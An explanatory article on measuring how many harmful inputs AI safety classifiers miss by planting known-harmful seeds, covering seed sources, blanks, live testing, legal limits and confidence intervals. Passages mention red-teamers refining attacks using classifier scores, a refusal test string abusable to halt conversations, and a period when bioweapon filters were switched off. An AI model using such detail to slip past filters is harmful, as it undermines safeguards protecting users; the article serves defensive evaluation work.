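# Estimating the recall of safety classifiers with planted known-harmful samples

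## What does recall measure, and why plant known harmful inputs?

A safety classifier, or content filter, is a program that marks the inputs or outputs of an AI system or online platform as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to block requests for help with weapons, and social media platforms use them to find hate speech. When a classifier blocks something harmless, the user notices and may complain. When it lets something harmful through, usually nobody notices, because no one looks at it again. One way to estimate how often this happens is to plant inputs known to be harmful in the traffic and measure the share that the classifier catches. Testers use that share as a guide to how it handles the harmful inputs that real users send.

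### The four counts

Most safety classifiers give each input a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of harm, and flag inputs that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an OpenAI moderation model that gives each text eight scores, one for each category of undesired content, such as self-harm or harassment. What counts as a flag is also a choice. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mix of Ukrainian and Russian), counts a message as flagged if the service recommends reviewing or blocking it, but not if the service only records it.

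Suppose that a classifier screens 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 1,200, and 900 of those flags are correct.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 300 (false positives) | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives, or misses) | 998,700 (true negatives) | 998,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

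- Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 900 / 1,200 = 75%.
- The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier wrongly flags: 300 / 999,000, or about 0.03%.
- Prevalence is the share of all inputs that are harmful: 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1%.

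Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. In the table it is 99.96%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) made this point in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, about a European Union law that requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but removed only a third of the toxic comments. They argue that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall.

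Precision falls as harmful inputs get rarer, even if the classifier doesn't change. If recall stays at 90% and *f* at 0.03%, but the number of harmful inputs drops from 1,000 to 100, the classifier makes 90 correct flags and the same 300 false ones, so precision drops from 75% to 23%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for a real detector, meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. At a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when attacks made up 2% of cases. By calculation, it would be 0.4% if attacks made up 0.1%. Precision also depended on which harmless cases were used. With attacks still at 2%, it was 11.7% against ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% against ones that were hard to tell from attacks.

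Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier catches. It depends on the mix of those inputs, but it does not fall merely because they become rarer. If a classifier catches 99% of blunt harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones, its recall can be anywhere between those figures, depending on how many of each kind arrive. A recall figure therefore applies to a particular population of harmful inputs, and the population that usually matters is the one in real traffic.

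### What it costs to find the misses

The top row of the table is quick to fill in. At thirty seconds each, a reviewer can read the 1,200 flagged inputs in ten hours and find that 900 are harmful. The bottom row is harder because the 100 misses are scattered among the 998,800 inputs that the classifier let through (its unflagged stream), at a rate of about one in every 10,000.

Someone who labels 10,000 of these inputs at random will find one miss on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. Finding 30 takes about 300,000 labels, or 2,500 hours at the same pace. Even 30 misses give an imprecise estimate. The rough 95% interval is 67 to 143 misses in the whole stream, which puts recall between 86% and 93%.

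Wei and colleagues give the general formula. To estimate a share *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

labels. That comes to 865 labels when *p* is one in ten, 9,508 when it is one in 100, and 95,941 when it is one in 1,000. At one in 10,000 the formula gives about 960,000, which is nearly the entire unflagged stream of the example. (The formula assumes a stream much larger than the sample. Allowing for the finite stream brings the figure down to about 490,000, still a hopeless amount of reading for most purposes.)

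The method works well where harm is common. Wei and colleagues used it on Reddit, where personal attacks made up about 7% of the visible comments they sampled from the politics forum. They calculated that labeling about 1,400 randomly chosen comments would be enough there, and found that moderators were removing at most about a tenth of the attacks. Sampling more heavily where a second classifier gives high scores reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in their simulations, which would still leave 150,000 to collect where 300,000 were needed.

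Readers' mistakes add to the difficulty. If readers wrongly mark one harmless input in 1,000 as harmful, 300,000 labels produce about 300 false misses alongside the 30 real ones, so every apparent miss needs a second review.

The rarity of harm varies greatly by category, and some categories are rarer than in the example. Markov and colleagues reported in 2023 that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. If a classifier caught 90% of the self-harm prompts, the ones it missed would be about one in 25,000 of all prompts. Such figures can be unreliable. In one of the paper's experiments, 3.4% of randomly chosen samples had some undesired label, most often for sexual content, and 0.09% had the self-harm label, more than twice the 0.04% reported for user prompts. The experiment drew about 2,000 samples in each of three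 rounds, so if the percentages cover all three, the 0.09% represents only five or six texts.

More recent figures are of the same order. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate also depends on whether messages or people are counted. In a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had a conversation with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly.

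Operators can't replace this labelling with the figures they already collect. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the thresholds of several filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Flag rates help predict how often a filter will get in the way of ordinary users, but they are compatible with almost any recall. Cunningham and colleagues looked for misses separately, through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the filter. Red-teaming shows how hard a determined attacker must work, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful traffic that the filter catches.

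If the number of blocked inputs falls by a third, users may be sending fewer harmful inputs or the classifier may be missing more of them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents in commercial use, recommends tracking the filter's allow and block rates but cautions that these are not estimates of its error rates. To estimate error rates, an operator needs either samples that someone has judged independently or examples whose labels are known in advance.

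### Seeds and the recovery rate

Planting supplies examples of the second sort. A seed is an input known to be harmful that a tester plants to see whether the classifier catches it, and the ordinary conversation, document or traffic around it is its host. A native positive, by contrast, is a harmful input that arrived by itself in real traffic. The recovery rate is the share of seeds that the classifier catches:

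*R_s* = seeds caught / seeds planted

If a tester plants 200 seeds and the classifier catches 180, then *R_s* is 90%. The tester has a record of every seed, so they can find the 20 misses by checking a list of 200 instead of reading the unflagged stream. Analytical chemists do much the same when they add a known amount of a substance to a sample and measure how much of it their method recovers.

A recovery rate has two uses. The more modest one is to check that a filter still works. A filter with a good model can still fail because a setting is wrong or traffic takes a route around it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a large failure of this kind, based on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic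 through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so finding the affected traffic later required going back to the raw transcripts.

Sending a few seeds through those platforms would presumably have exposed the fault on the first day. But seeds test only the routes they are sent through, and someone would have had to think of including these platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's previous risk report had not considered them as a source of risk at all. Once it knew of the gap, Anthropic ran one of its language models over every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning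 misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was itself acting as a classifier, so the reliability of the result depends on its recall.

The seeds for this kind of check need not resemble real harmful traffic very closely. If the recovery rate for the same seeds fell from 95% last month to 40% today, something has broken, regardless of what users are sending.

The more ambitious use is to correct a count. The classifier in the table has 900 confirmed catches, and an operator who wants to know how many harmful inputs there were in all can divide by the recovery rate: 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. The estimate of 100 misses comes without anyone reading an unflagged input. Here the resemblance matters a great deal, because the calculation treats the recovery rate as if it were a different quantity, native recall:

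*R_n* = native positives caught / all native positives

In the table, *R_n* is 900 / 1,000. The operator wants this number but cannot observe it, because the denominator includes the 100 misses. *R_s* is easy to observe, but it describes inputs that the tester wrote or selected.

The two can differ in either direction. Say the tester writes blunt, textbook examples of harm and the classifier catches 190 of the 200. *R_s* is then 95%, the corrected count is 947, and the operator believes there were 47 misses when there were 100. Or say a red team writes examples that are hard to detect and the classifier catches only 140. *R_s* is then 70%, the corrected count is 1,286, and the operator estimates 386 misses, almost four times the true number.

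Test samples can be easier or harder to catch than real harmful inputs. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that one filter caught 86.2% of original malicious records and 99.9% of synthetic ones. OpenAI, by contrast, picks many of its test conversations because they are likely to draw a bad response from the model, and states that the error rates on them do not represent average production traffic. With a hand-written test set, it may be impossible to tell whether the measured recall is too high or too low. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) measured a recall of 0.688 for a guardrail on such a set, and leaves open whether recall would be higher or lower on real traffic until someone measures it on a representative sample.

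Older, indirect evidence suggests that classifiers can respond quite differently to invented and real harmful text. Markov and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on production traffic, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For self-harm, a model trained on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data raised the score only to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised it to 0.621. These results concern training, so they do not show whether a finished classifier would catch synthetic seeds more or less often than native positives, but they make it hard to assume that the two rates are equal.

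How well a seeded test estimates recall therefore depends on the gap between *R_s* and *R_n*. Planting more seeds does not close this gap. With two thousand textbook seeds instead of two hundred, the operator would measure the 95% more precisely but would still estimate 47 misses.

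## How is a seeded test designed and run?

Before planting anything, the tester chooses which inputs count as harmful, where the seeds come from and what surrounds them, and these choices cause much of the gap between the recovery rate and native recall. The tester sets a policy, collects seeds, asks experts to confirm that they are harmful, places them in hosts, records what each layer of the filter does with them, and then removes them from the operator's records.

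### The policy and the unit

An input is harmful only under some rule, and that rule has to come from outside the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) observe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that, in practice, "safe" often means whatever the deployed classifier lets through. Under that definition, every classifier has a recall of 100%. Sandoval and Topcu instead ask how often the classifier departs from the operator's written policy.

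Their policy counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply itself contains nothing harmful. Two of their three classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, were not trained on this rule. On one dataset, these two caught a share of such violations about twelve percentage points lower than for the kinds they were trained on. These are still misses for the operator, but they reflect a difference in policy more than a failure to recognise harm, so seeds of this kind are worth reporting separately.

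The tester also has to decide whether the policy applies to single messages, whole conversations or documents. A user can spread a request for weapon-making instructions over ten messages that are each harmless alone. This conversation counts as one harmful item if it is judged as a whole, but contains none if each message is judged separately. A filter that reads one message at a time will probably miss the request. More context can also show that an item is harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Seeds should be in the same unit that the operator counts, because a recovery rate for messages cannot be used to correct a count of conversations.

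### Where seeds come from

Seeds commonly come from five sources, which differ in cost and in how easily the seeds leak. A seed has leaked if the classifier or its developers have already been exposed to it or to a close copy. When seeds have leaked, the recovery rate partly measures memorization.

| Source | Main cost | Likely route into training data |
|---|---|---|
| Archived real violations | Privacy clearance, and reviewers' time to relabel old cases | Developers train the classifier on the same archive |
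| Human-written examples | Expert hours, which are scarcest for weapons | Developers use the last test's misses to improve the classifier |
| Model-generated examples | Little to produce, but experts must still check each label | The same model and instructions produced the training examples |
| Translations and paraphrases | A fluent reviewer, to confirm that the harm survived | The training data already contains the original |
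| Public benchmark items | Almost nothing | Anyone can download the items and train on them |

Archived violations have the advantage of being real, but the archive holds only violations that were detected. An archive filled by an old filter contains nothing that the filter missed, so user reports and investigations are better sources than the filter's own flags. To limit leakage, the tester can use only cases that arrived after the developers collected their training data, and discard any that closely resemble a training example.

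Written and generated seeds can cover harms that the archive lacks, and they can be used when real data is confidential. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from example prompts the NNSA provided. The weakness of such seeds is that they tend to be clear-cut. Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic examples, although it reports that the classifier still performed well.

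Benchmark items are convenient for comparing filters but risky for estimating recall, because a filter may have trained on similar data. Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets. One of the classifiers, WildGuard, comes from the same project as one of the datasets, WildGuardMix. WildGuard agreed with their policy on 93.2% of the WildGuardMix items, more than either of the other classifiers, and they attribute its small room for improvement to training on this kind of data. That may not be the whole explanation, since WildGuard also did best on the other dataset.

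Seeds can stop being an independent test once their results are used to revise the classifier. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, turned simulated attacks on a chatbot into rules for security monitoring software, leaving out the attacks' wording so that the rules would describe a type of attack rather than one example. The first version matched keywords and detected none of 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, which led to a rewrite. In a live monitoring system, the new rules detected 15 of the 50, but only 7 of 50 from a second collection, HarmBench. The collections differ and the samples are small, so the difference proves little. Still, AdvBench was no longer an independent test of the new rules, because its results had shaped them.

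The same thing may have happened in the nuclear project. Anthropic ran its prompts through the classifier, discussed the results with the NNSA, refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, but does not say whether the last round used new prompts. If it reused earlier ones, the figure partly reflects how well the company had tuned the classifier to them.

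Developers should therefore stop using a seed to estimate recall once it has led them to change the classifier. They can still use it in routine checks that the filter is running. This requires careful records, and Maiorano's system is a good model. Every test prompt has a permanent identifier, any change to its text requires a new identifier, and a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) reveals unrecorded edits.

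### Confirming the labels

Experts should label the seeds before they see the classifier's results. Suppose the classifier misses 20 of 200 seeds, and the experts, seeing its low scores, decide that 8 of the 20 were only borderline and drop them. The recovery rate rises from 180/200, or 90%, to 180/192, or 94%, although the classifier has not changed. In the nuclear project, the NNSA saw the classifier's results when it confirmed the labels. Its officials were free to disagree, but their agreement would have been stronger evidence if they had labelled the prompts first.

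A sound routine is to have two experts label each candidate separately, with harmless items mixed in so that they cannot assume everything is harmful. If they disagree, a third expert can decide, and the tester can report the disputed seeds separately. Discarding the disputed seeds would leave only the obvious cases, which are probably the easiest for the classifier to catch.

Each planted item needs its own harm label, not one inherited from its category. Sandoval and Topcu injected items from ten harm categories into recorded traffic, and every category contained some items that their judge, the language model GPT-5-Nano, labeled safe. The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for sorting candidates, but a person should confirm the final set because a language model may mislabel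 the same texts that the classifier does.

Someone also needs to check that the seeds exist. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested software that records what AI agents do and removes passwords and access keys from the record. An early draft reported the software's recall as 100%, based on two scenarios that turned out to contain no planted secret. The software missed the secret in a third scenario in all ten runs, but that secret was an invented string that resembled none of the fourteen key formats the software was built to recognise. Seyedkazemi Ardebili withdrew the 100% figure and built a new set with one realistic key for each format. The software removed all fourteen keys in each of ten records.

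This second result is also limited, because when the tester models seeds on the classifier's rules, a high recovery rate shows only that the rules work as written. It doesn't show whether the classifier would catch keys in a format the rules don't cover. The tester should choose seeds according to the operator's policy, including kinds the classifier is bound to miss. Seyedkazemi Ardebili partly did this. One older type of key looks exactly like an ordinary identifier, so no pattern can tell them apart, and the test scores that type separately to keep the blind spot visible.

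### Hosts and blanks

Most real harmful inputs arrive in the middle of a conversation, in a particular language and through a particular product, so a seed sent by itself may be much easier to spot. Matched hosts resemble the surroundings of native positives in these ways. Nobody has a full list of native positives, so the tester usually has to match hosts to the confirmed catches, which may differ from the misses.

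The seed must then fit the document it is placed in. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of how language models use financial documents, inserted a paragraph into each of twelve real company filings. The researchers first deleted passages that contradicted the new paragraph. A program then confirmed that the insertion appeared exactly once and had left no unusual blank lines or spacing, since a classifier could learn or react to such traces. People need to judge whether the text reads naturally. In *CIPHER* (2026), two experts reviewed 895 short passages that GPT-5.5 had written to fill gaps in consumer complaints and medical records. They checked that each passage sounded natural, was consistent with the rest of the record and did not change the meaning of its sentence. Reviewer agreement was 84.4% on naturalness and 87.1% on consistency, so even a strong model's insertions need checking.

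Where a seed is placed can affect whether the system reads it at all. *Blocking Claude*, an engineer's informal account, describes a harmless string that Anthropic published for testing refusals. The string stopped Claude on a web page only when it was inside a block marked as code. Claude seemed to ignore it in headers and ordinary paragraphs, and often read a stored copy of the page instead of the current one. A tester who planted a seed in the wrong place would record a miss for something the classifier may never have received, so the test needs a separate check that the seed was delivered.

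Blanks are harmless items that the tester prepares and inserts exactly like seeds. They help detect the opposite error, in which the classifier reacts to how a seed is presented rather than to its harmful content. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* warns that the company's weapons filters react to patterns that resemble attempts to hide a request, such as text that looks like a cipher. Suppose a tester encodes 50 harmful requests and the filter flags 45. If it also flags 30 of 50 harmless requests in the same cipher, much of the 90% detection rate is a reaction to the cipher. That rate may still be right for native positives in the same cipher, since the filter would catch those for the same reason, but it shouldn't be used to estimate recall for harmful requests in plain language.

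Blanks that resemble harmful content are useful too. Along with the fourteen keys in each record, Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted nine legitimate strings that the software was supposed to leave alone. At first it deleted three of them in every run, because some of its rules checked only a string's length and the kinds of characters in it. Recall was perfect throughout, so a test without these blanks would have missed these errors.

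### Three places to insert

| Part of the system | Offline replay | Live traffic | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and threshold | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Routing and production settings | Not tested | Tested on the routes used | Tested on the routes used |
| Account history and usage limits | Not tested | Partly tested | Tested |
| Human review | Not tested | Tested | Tested, but out of the tester's sight |
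| Tester sees each layer's verdict | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

In an offline replay, the tester adds seeds to a copy of recorded traffic and runs it through the classifier away from users. Sandoval and Topcu did this for a system that detects changes in traffic. Each stream began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share drawn from an injected harm category rose steadily from zero to 30%. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 of these streams. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 streams with nothing injected, which served much the same purpose as blanks. Replay is inexpensive, repeatable and safe, but it cannot reveal problems in the parts of the live system that the copy leaves out. For example, it would not have revealed the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers for contractors. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that they have not tested their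 method in live deployment.

Planting seeds in live traffic tests the settings, blocking, logs and review queue together, but a seed may get past the input filter and the chatbot may answer it. To prevent this, the tester can send a fixed reply in place of the model's once the input filter has made its decision. The output filter then has no model output to check, so it needs a separate test.

Outsiders such as researchers and auditors can send seeds through an ordinary account, preferably with the operator's permission. This comes closest to a real user's experience, but the tester may see only a refusal and not know whether a classifier or the model produced it. Some operators provide more detail. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a reply, the programming interface reports a refusal along with a category and an explanation. Operators may also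 restrict or ban accounts that send many harmful requests, so the twentieth seed from an account may face a stricter system than the first. Outside testers therefore need to spread seeds over several accounts or accept that their results may reflect this stricter treatment.

Closer cooperation removes some of these limits. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores. The scores helped them refine their attacks, which is useful for finding weaknesses but a drawback for estimating recall, because seeds adjusted in response to the scores no longer represent what ordinary users send.

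### Recording, blinding and removal

The tester should record the verdict of every layer. Suppose that 50 seeds enter a chatbot and the input filter stops 40. Of the remaining 10, the model refuses 6 and answers 4, and the output filter blocks 2 of those answers. The input filter's recovery rate is 80% and the whole system's is 96%. The output filter's 2 out of 4 is a poor estimate of its general recovery rate, because it was tested only on seeds that had passed the input filter and that the model had answered. If the operator's count of harmful inputs comes from the input filter alone, the 80% rate is the one that applies to that count.

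If people review the classifier's flags, they should not know which items are seeds. A reviewer who recognises a seed may read it more carefully and give the expected answer. Reviewers would then confirm a larger share of flagged seeds than of flagged native positives, and the recovery rate would overstate the recall of the whole process. It is fairer to tell reviewers that the queue sometimes contains seeds, without identifying them. One or two coordinators should keep the list of seeds in a separate file, and test accounts need unremarkable names. The coordinators must also be able to step in before a seed leads to a police report.

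Anthropic describes a case in which the people writing the prompts were blinded by accident. Some of its red-teamers were sending deliberately worrying prompts to its systems without knowing that the nuclear classifier was running, and the classifier flagged the prompts. The red-teamers therefore could not have tailored their prompts to the classifier. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent, so we can't calculate a recovery rate.

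Afterwards the coordinators remove every seed and blank from the operator's statistics, enforcement records and future training data. In the example from the first section, the classifier correctly flagged 900 native inputs. If 180 caught seeds stay in the total, the operator divides 1,080 by the estimated recall of 0.9 and gets 1,200 harmful inputs instead of 1,000. The removal list should also account for seeds that never reached the classifier. The coordinators can exclude seeds lost to the tester's own mistake from the denominator of the recall estimate, but seeds that bypassed the classifier because of a fault in the system count as misses.

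### Material that testers cannot make or send

For some harms, making or holding a seed is a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law either blocked companies from testing whether AI systems could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. A new defence for authorised testers is meant to change this. The list of offences it can cover, in section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. The list includes possessing written advice on how to abuse children, which matters for chatbots. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) specifically mentions advice on grooming.

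The defence depends on further regulations and protects only people whom ministers authorise. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates for authorisation. It is uncertain how far the defence helps with seeded tests, because the memorandum defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material or help to create it, and does not expressly mention planting such material to test a filter.

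Testers have several substitutes, and each gives up something:

- A harmless test string shows whether an application handles a refusal correctly, but not whether a classifier recognises harm. It is also open to abuse. As Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains, anyone who could slip Anthropic's string into text that Claude would read could halt the conversation. By May 2026 Anthropic had disabled it.
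- For filters that look up known illegal images, the tester can add the codes of harmless pictures to a test copy of the list. This checks the lookup but cannot show how the system handles new images.
- For weapons, a seed can ask for dangerous information without containing any. Testing an output filter is harder because the seed would have to be the dangerous answer. Experts can write answers with the critical details missing or wrong, though the filter may find these easier or harder to recognise than real ones.
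- An authorised body can keep the real material, run the test itself and pass on only the verdicts.

Publishing a seed set raises similar problems. Sandoval and Topcu release labels and scripts that rebuild their test sets from the original public sources, and do not redistribute the harmful text.

### A design with 200 seeds

Suppose an operator wants to test a chatbot's input filter in four categories, with 50 seeds in each. The unit is a user's message and the conversation before it. All the numbers that follow are invented.

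| Category | Archived | Expert-written | Model-generated | Translated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Threats and hate | 25 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Fraud | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 5 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 200 |

The archive supplies the most samples for categories with many real cases and the fewest for weapons. The tester leaves out benchmark items because of the risk of leakage. The tester collects 260 candidates, expecting the experts to reject some, and mixes in 140 harmless items. Two experts each label all 400 items without seeing any scores. At three minutes an item, the labeling takes them a total of 40 hours.

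The tester draws 200 recent conversations to use as hosts, removes personal details and matches them to confirmed violations by language, length and product. The tester then makes two copies of each host, one ending with a seed and the other with a blank on a similar subject, such as a question about the history of chemical weapons. All 400 items first go through an offline replay, and the coordinators don't show the results to the filter's developers until the live run is over. In the live run, 40 test accounts send the same items over 20 working days, ten seeds and ten blanks a day. A fixed reply replaces the chatbot's answer.

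Say the live run gives these results for the 200 pairs:

| | Blank flagged | Blank not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seed flagged | 6 | 170 |
| Seed not flagged | 1 | 23 |

The filter caught 176 seeds, a recovery rate of 88%. In six of those pairs it also flagged the blank, so it may have been reacting to the host. If so, only 170 catches, or 85% of the seeds, were due to the harmful content. If the replay caught 184 seeds, eight more than the live run, the tester should look for a fault in the routing or settings.

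Equal numbers in each category make it possible to compare categories, but they distort the overall figure. Suppose that the filter caught 48 of the self-harm seeds, 46 of the threats, 47 of the frauds and 35 of the weapons requests. If real harmful traffic is 40% self-harm, 35% threats and hate, 24% fraud and 1% weapons, the weighted recovery rate is

0.40 × 96% + 0.35 × 92% + 0.24 × 94% + 0.01 × 70% ≈ 94%

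and not 88%. The operator has to estimate the mix, usually from confirmed catches, which under-represent whatever the filter is worst at catching. The 94% also hides the weapons result, where the filter missed 15 of 50 seeds in what may be the most dangerous category.

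## How many seeds are needed, and how precise is the result?

Repeating a seeded test with new seeds would probably give a slightly different recovery rate. With 200 independent seeds and a true rate of 90%, chance typically moves the result by about two percentage points, and occasionally by more than four. The result can vary much more if there are fewer seeds or if the seeds closely resemble one another.

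### The interval around a recovery rate

The usual calculation treats the seeds as independent draws from a large pool of samples the tester could have written or collected. If the classifier would catch a share *p* of that pool, the number it catches out of *n* seeds follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. This holds even if the classifier always labels the same text the same way, because the randomness comes from which seeds are drawn.

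The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(*R_s*(1 − *R_s*) / *n*). It works badly when the rate is close to 100%, as most developers hope it will be. If the classifier catches 20 seeds out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports a simulation of a classifier with a true recall of 95%, tested on 20 positives at a time. Only 66% of the textbook intervals contained the true value. Such a classifier catches all 20 about 36% of the time, and each time the formula gives this zero-width interval.

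The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

(*R_s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*R_s*(1 − *R_s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre of the interval is roughly what the tester would get by adding two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses to the results, which matters a lot with 20 seeds and very little with 2,000. For 180 catches out of 200, the formula becomes

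(0.9 + 0.0096 ± 0.0427) / 1.0192

or about 0.85 to 0.93. That would only just support a claim that the classifier catches more than 85% of such seeds.

To plan a test, the tester can turn the textbook formula round. For a margin of *d* on either side, the number of independent seeds is about

*n* = 1.96² × *R_s*(1 − *R_s*) / *d*²

so a margin of 3 points at a recovery rate of 0.9 takes about 384.

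| Expected recovery rate | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 323 | 896 | 8,067 |
| 0.80 | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 0.90 | 138 | 384 | 3,457 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 203 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many seeds. The smallest numbers in the table are somewhat too low because they come from the formula that fails near 100% recall. In Anglin, a more reliable interval requires 93 positives for a 5-point margin at a recall of 0.95, compared with 73 in the table.

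Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so rare harms need no more seeds than common ones. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) describes how Yahoo monitored classifiers that sort email into categories such as travel and invoices. In its illustrative example, editors label 5,000 random emails to find 246 that belong to a category. The classifier catches 138 of them, for a recall of 56%, plus or minus 6.2 points. If the category were a hundred times rarer, editors would have to label about 500,000 emails for the same margin, but a tester would still need only 246 seeds.

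The interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of seeds, not for any systematic difference between seeds and native positives. When the operator uses the recovery rate to correct a count, the random error from choosing seeds carries over into the corrected count.

### When the classifier misses nothing

A classifier that catches every seed may still miss other harmful samples. If the true miss rate were 1%, the classifier would catch 300 independent seeds in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 catches and no misses, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. This bound is one-sided because the tester only needs an upper limit on the miss rate. For *n* seeds with no misses, the bound is roughly 3 / *n*.

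*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether AI models produce harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers. A classifier that misses one seed in 1,000 would catch every seed in a 520-seed test 59% of the time.

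A single miss in 300 seeds raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would need 473 seeds with no more than one miss to bring it back to 1%. The tester should fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds after a miss until the bound is acceptable again would make the stated confidence too high.

### Paraphrases and other clusters

Seeds are often far from independent. Suppose that the tester wrote only 20 prompts and reached 200 seeds by making ten paraphrases of each. If the classifier recognises one version of a prompt, it will probably recognise most of the others, so the tenth version adds little information. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

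design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of seeds in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If *ρ* is 0, the paraphrases are as good as independent seeds. If it is 1, the classifier catches or misses all ten together. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 200 seeds carry the information of 200 / 5.5, or about 36. This is their effective sample size. If the classifier catches 90% of them, the Wilson interval based on 36 seeds runs from about 0.76 to 0.96, instead of 0.85 to 0.93.

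Adding more paraphrases of the same prompts hardly improves precision. At this correlation, 20 prompts can never give more precision than 40 independent seeds (20 / 0.5), however many versions each has. Using 100 prompts with two versions each would give the precision of about 133 independent seeds. Anglin calculates that with 400 texts, a recall of 0.9 and a correlation of only 0.1, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if the texts come in groups of ten and 9.3 if they come in groups of fifty.

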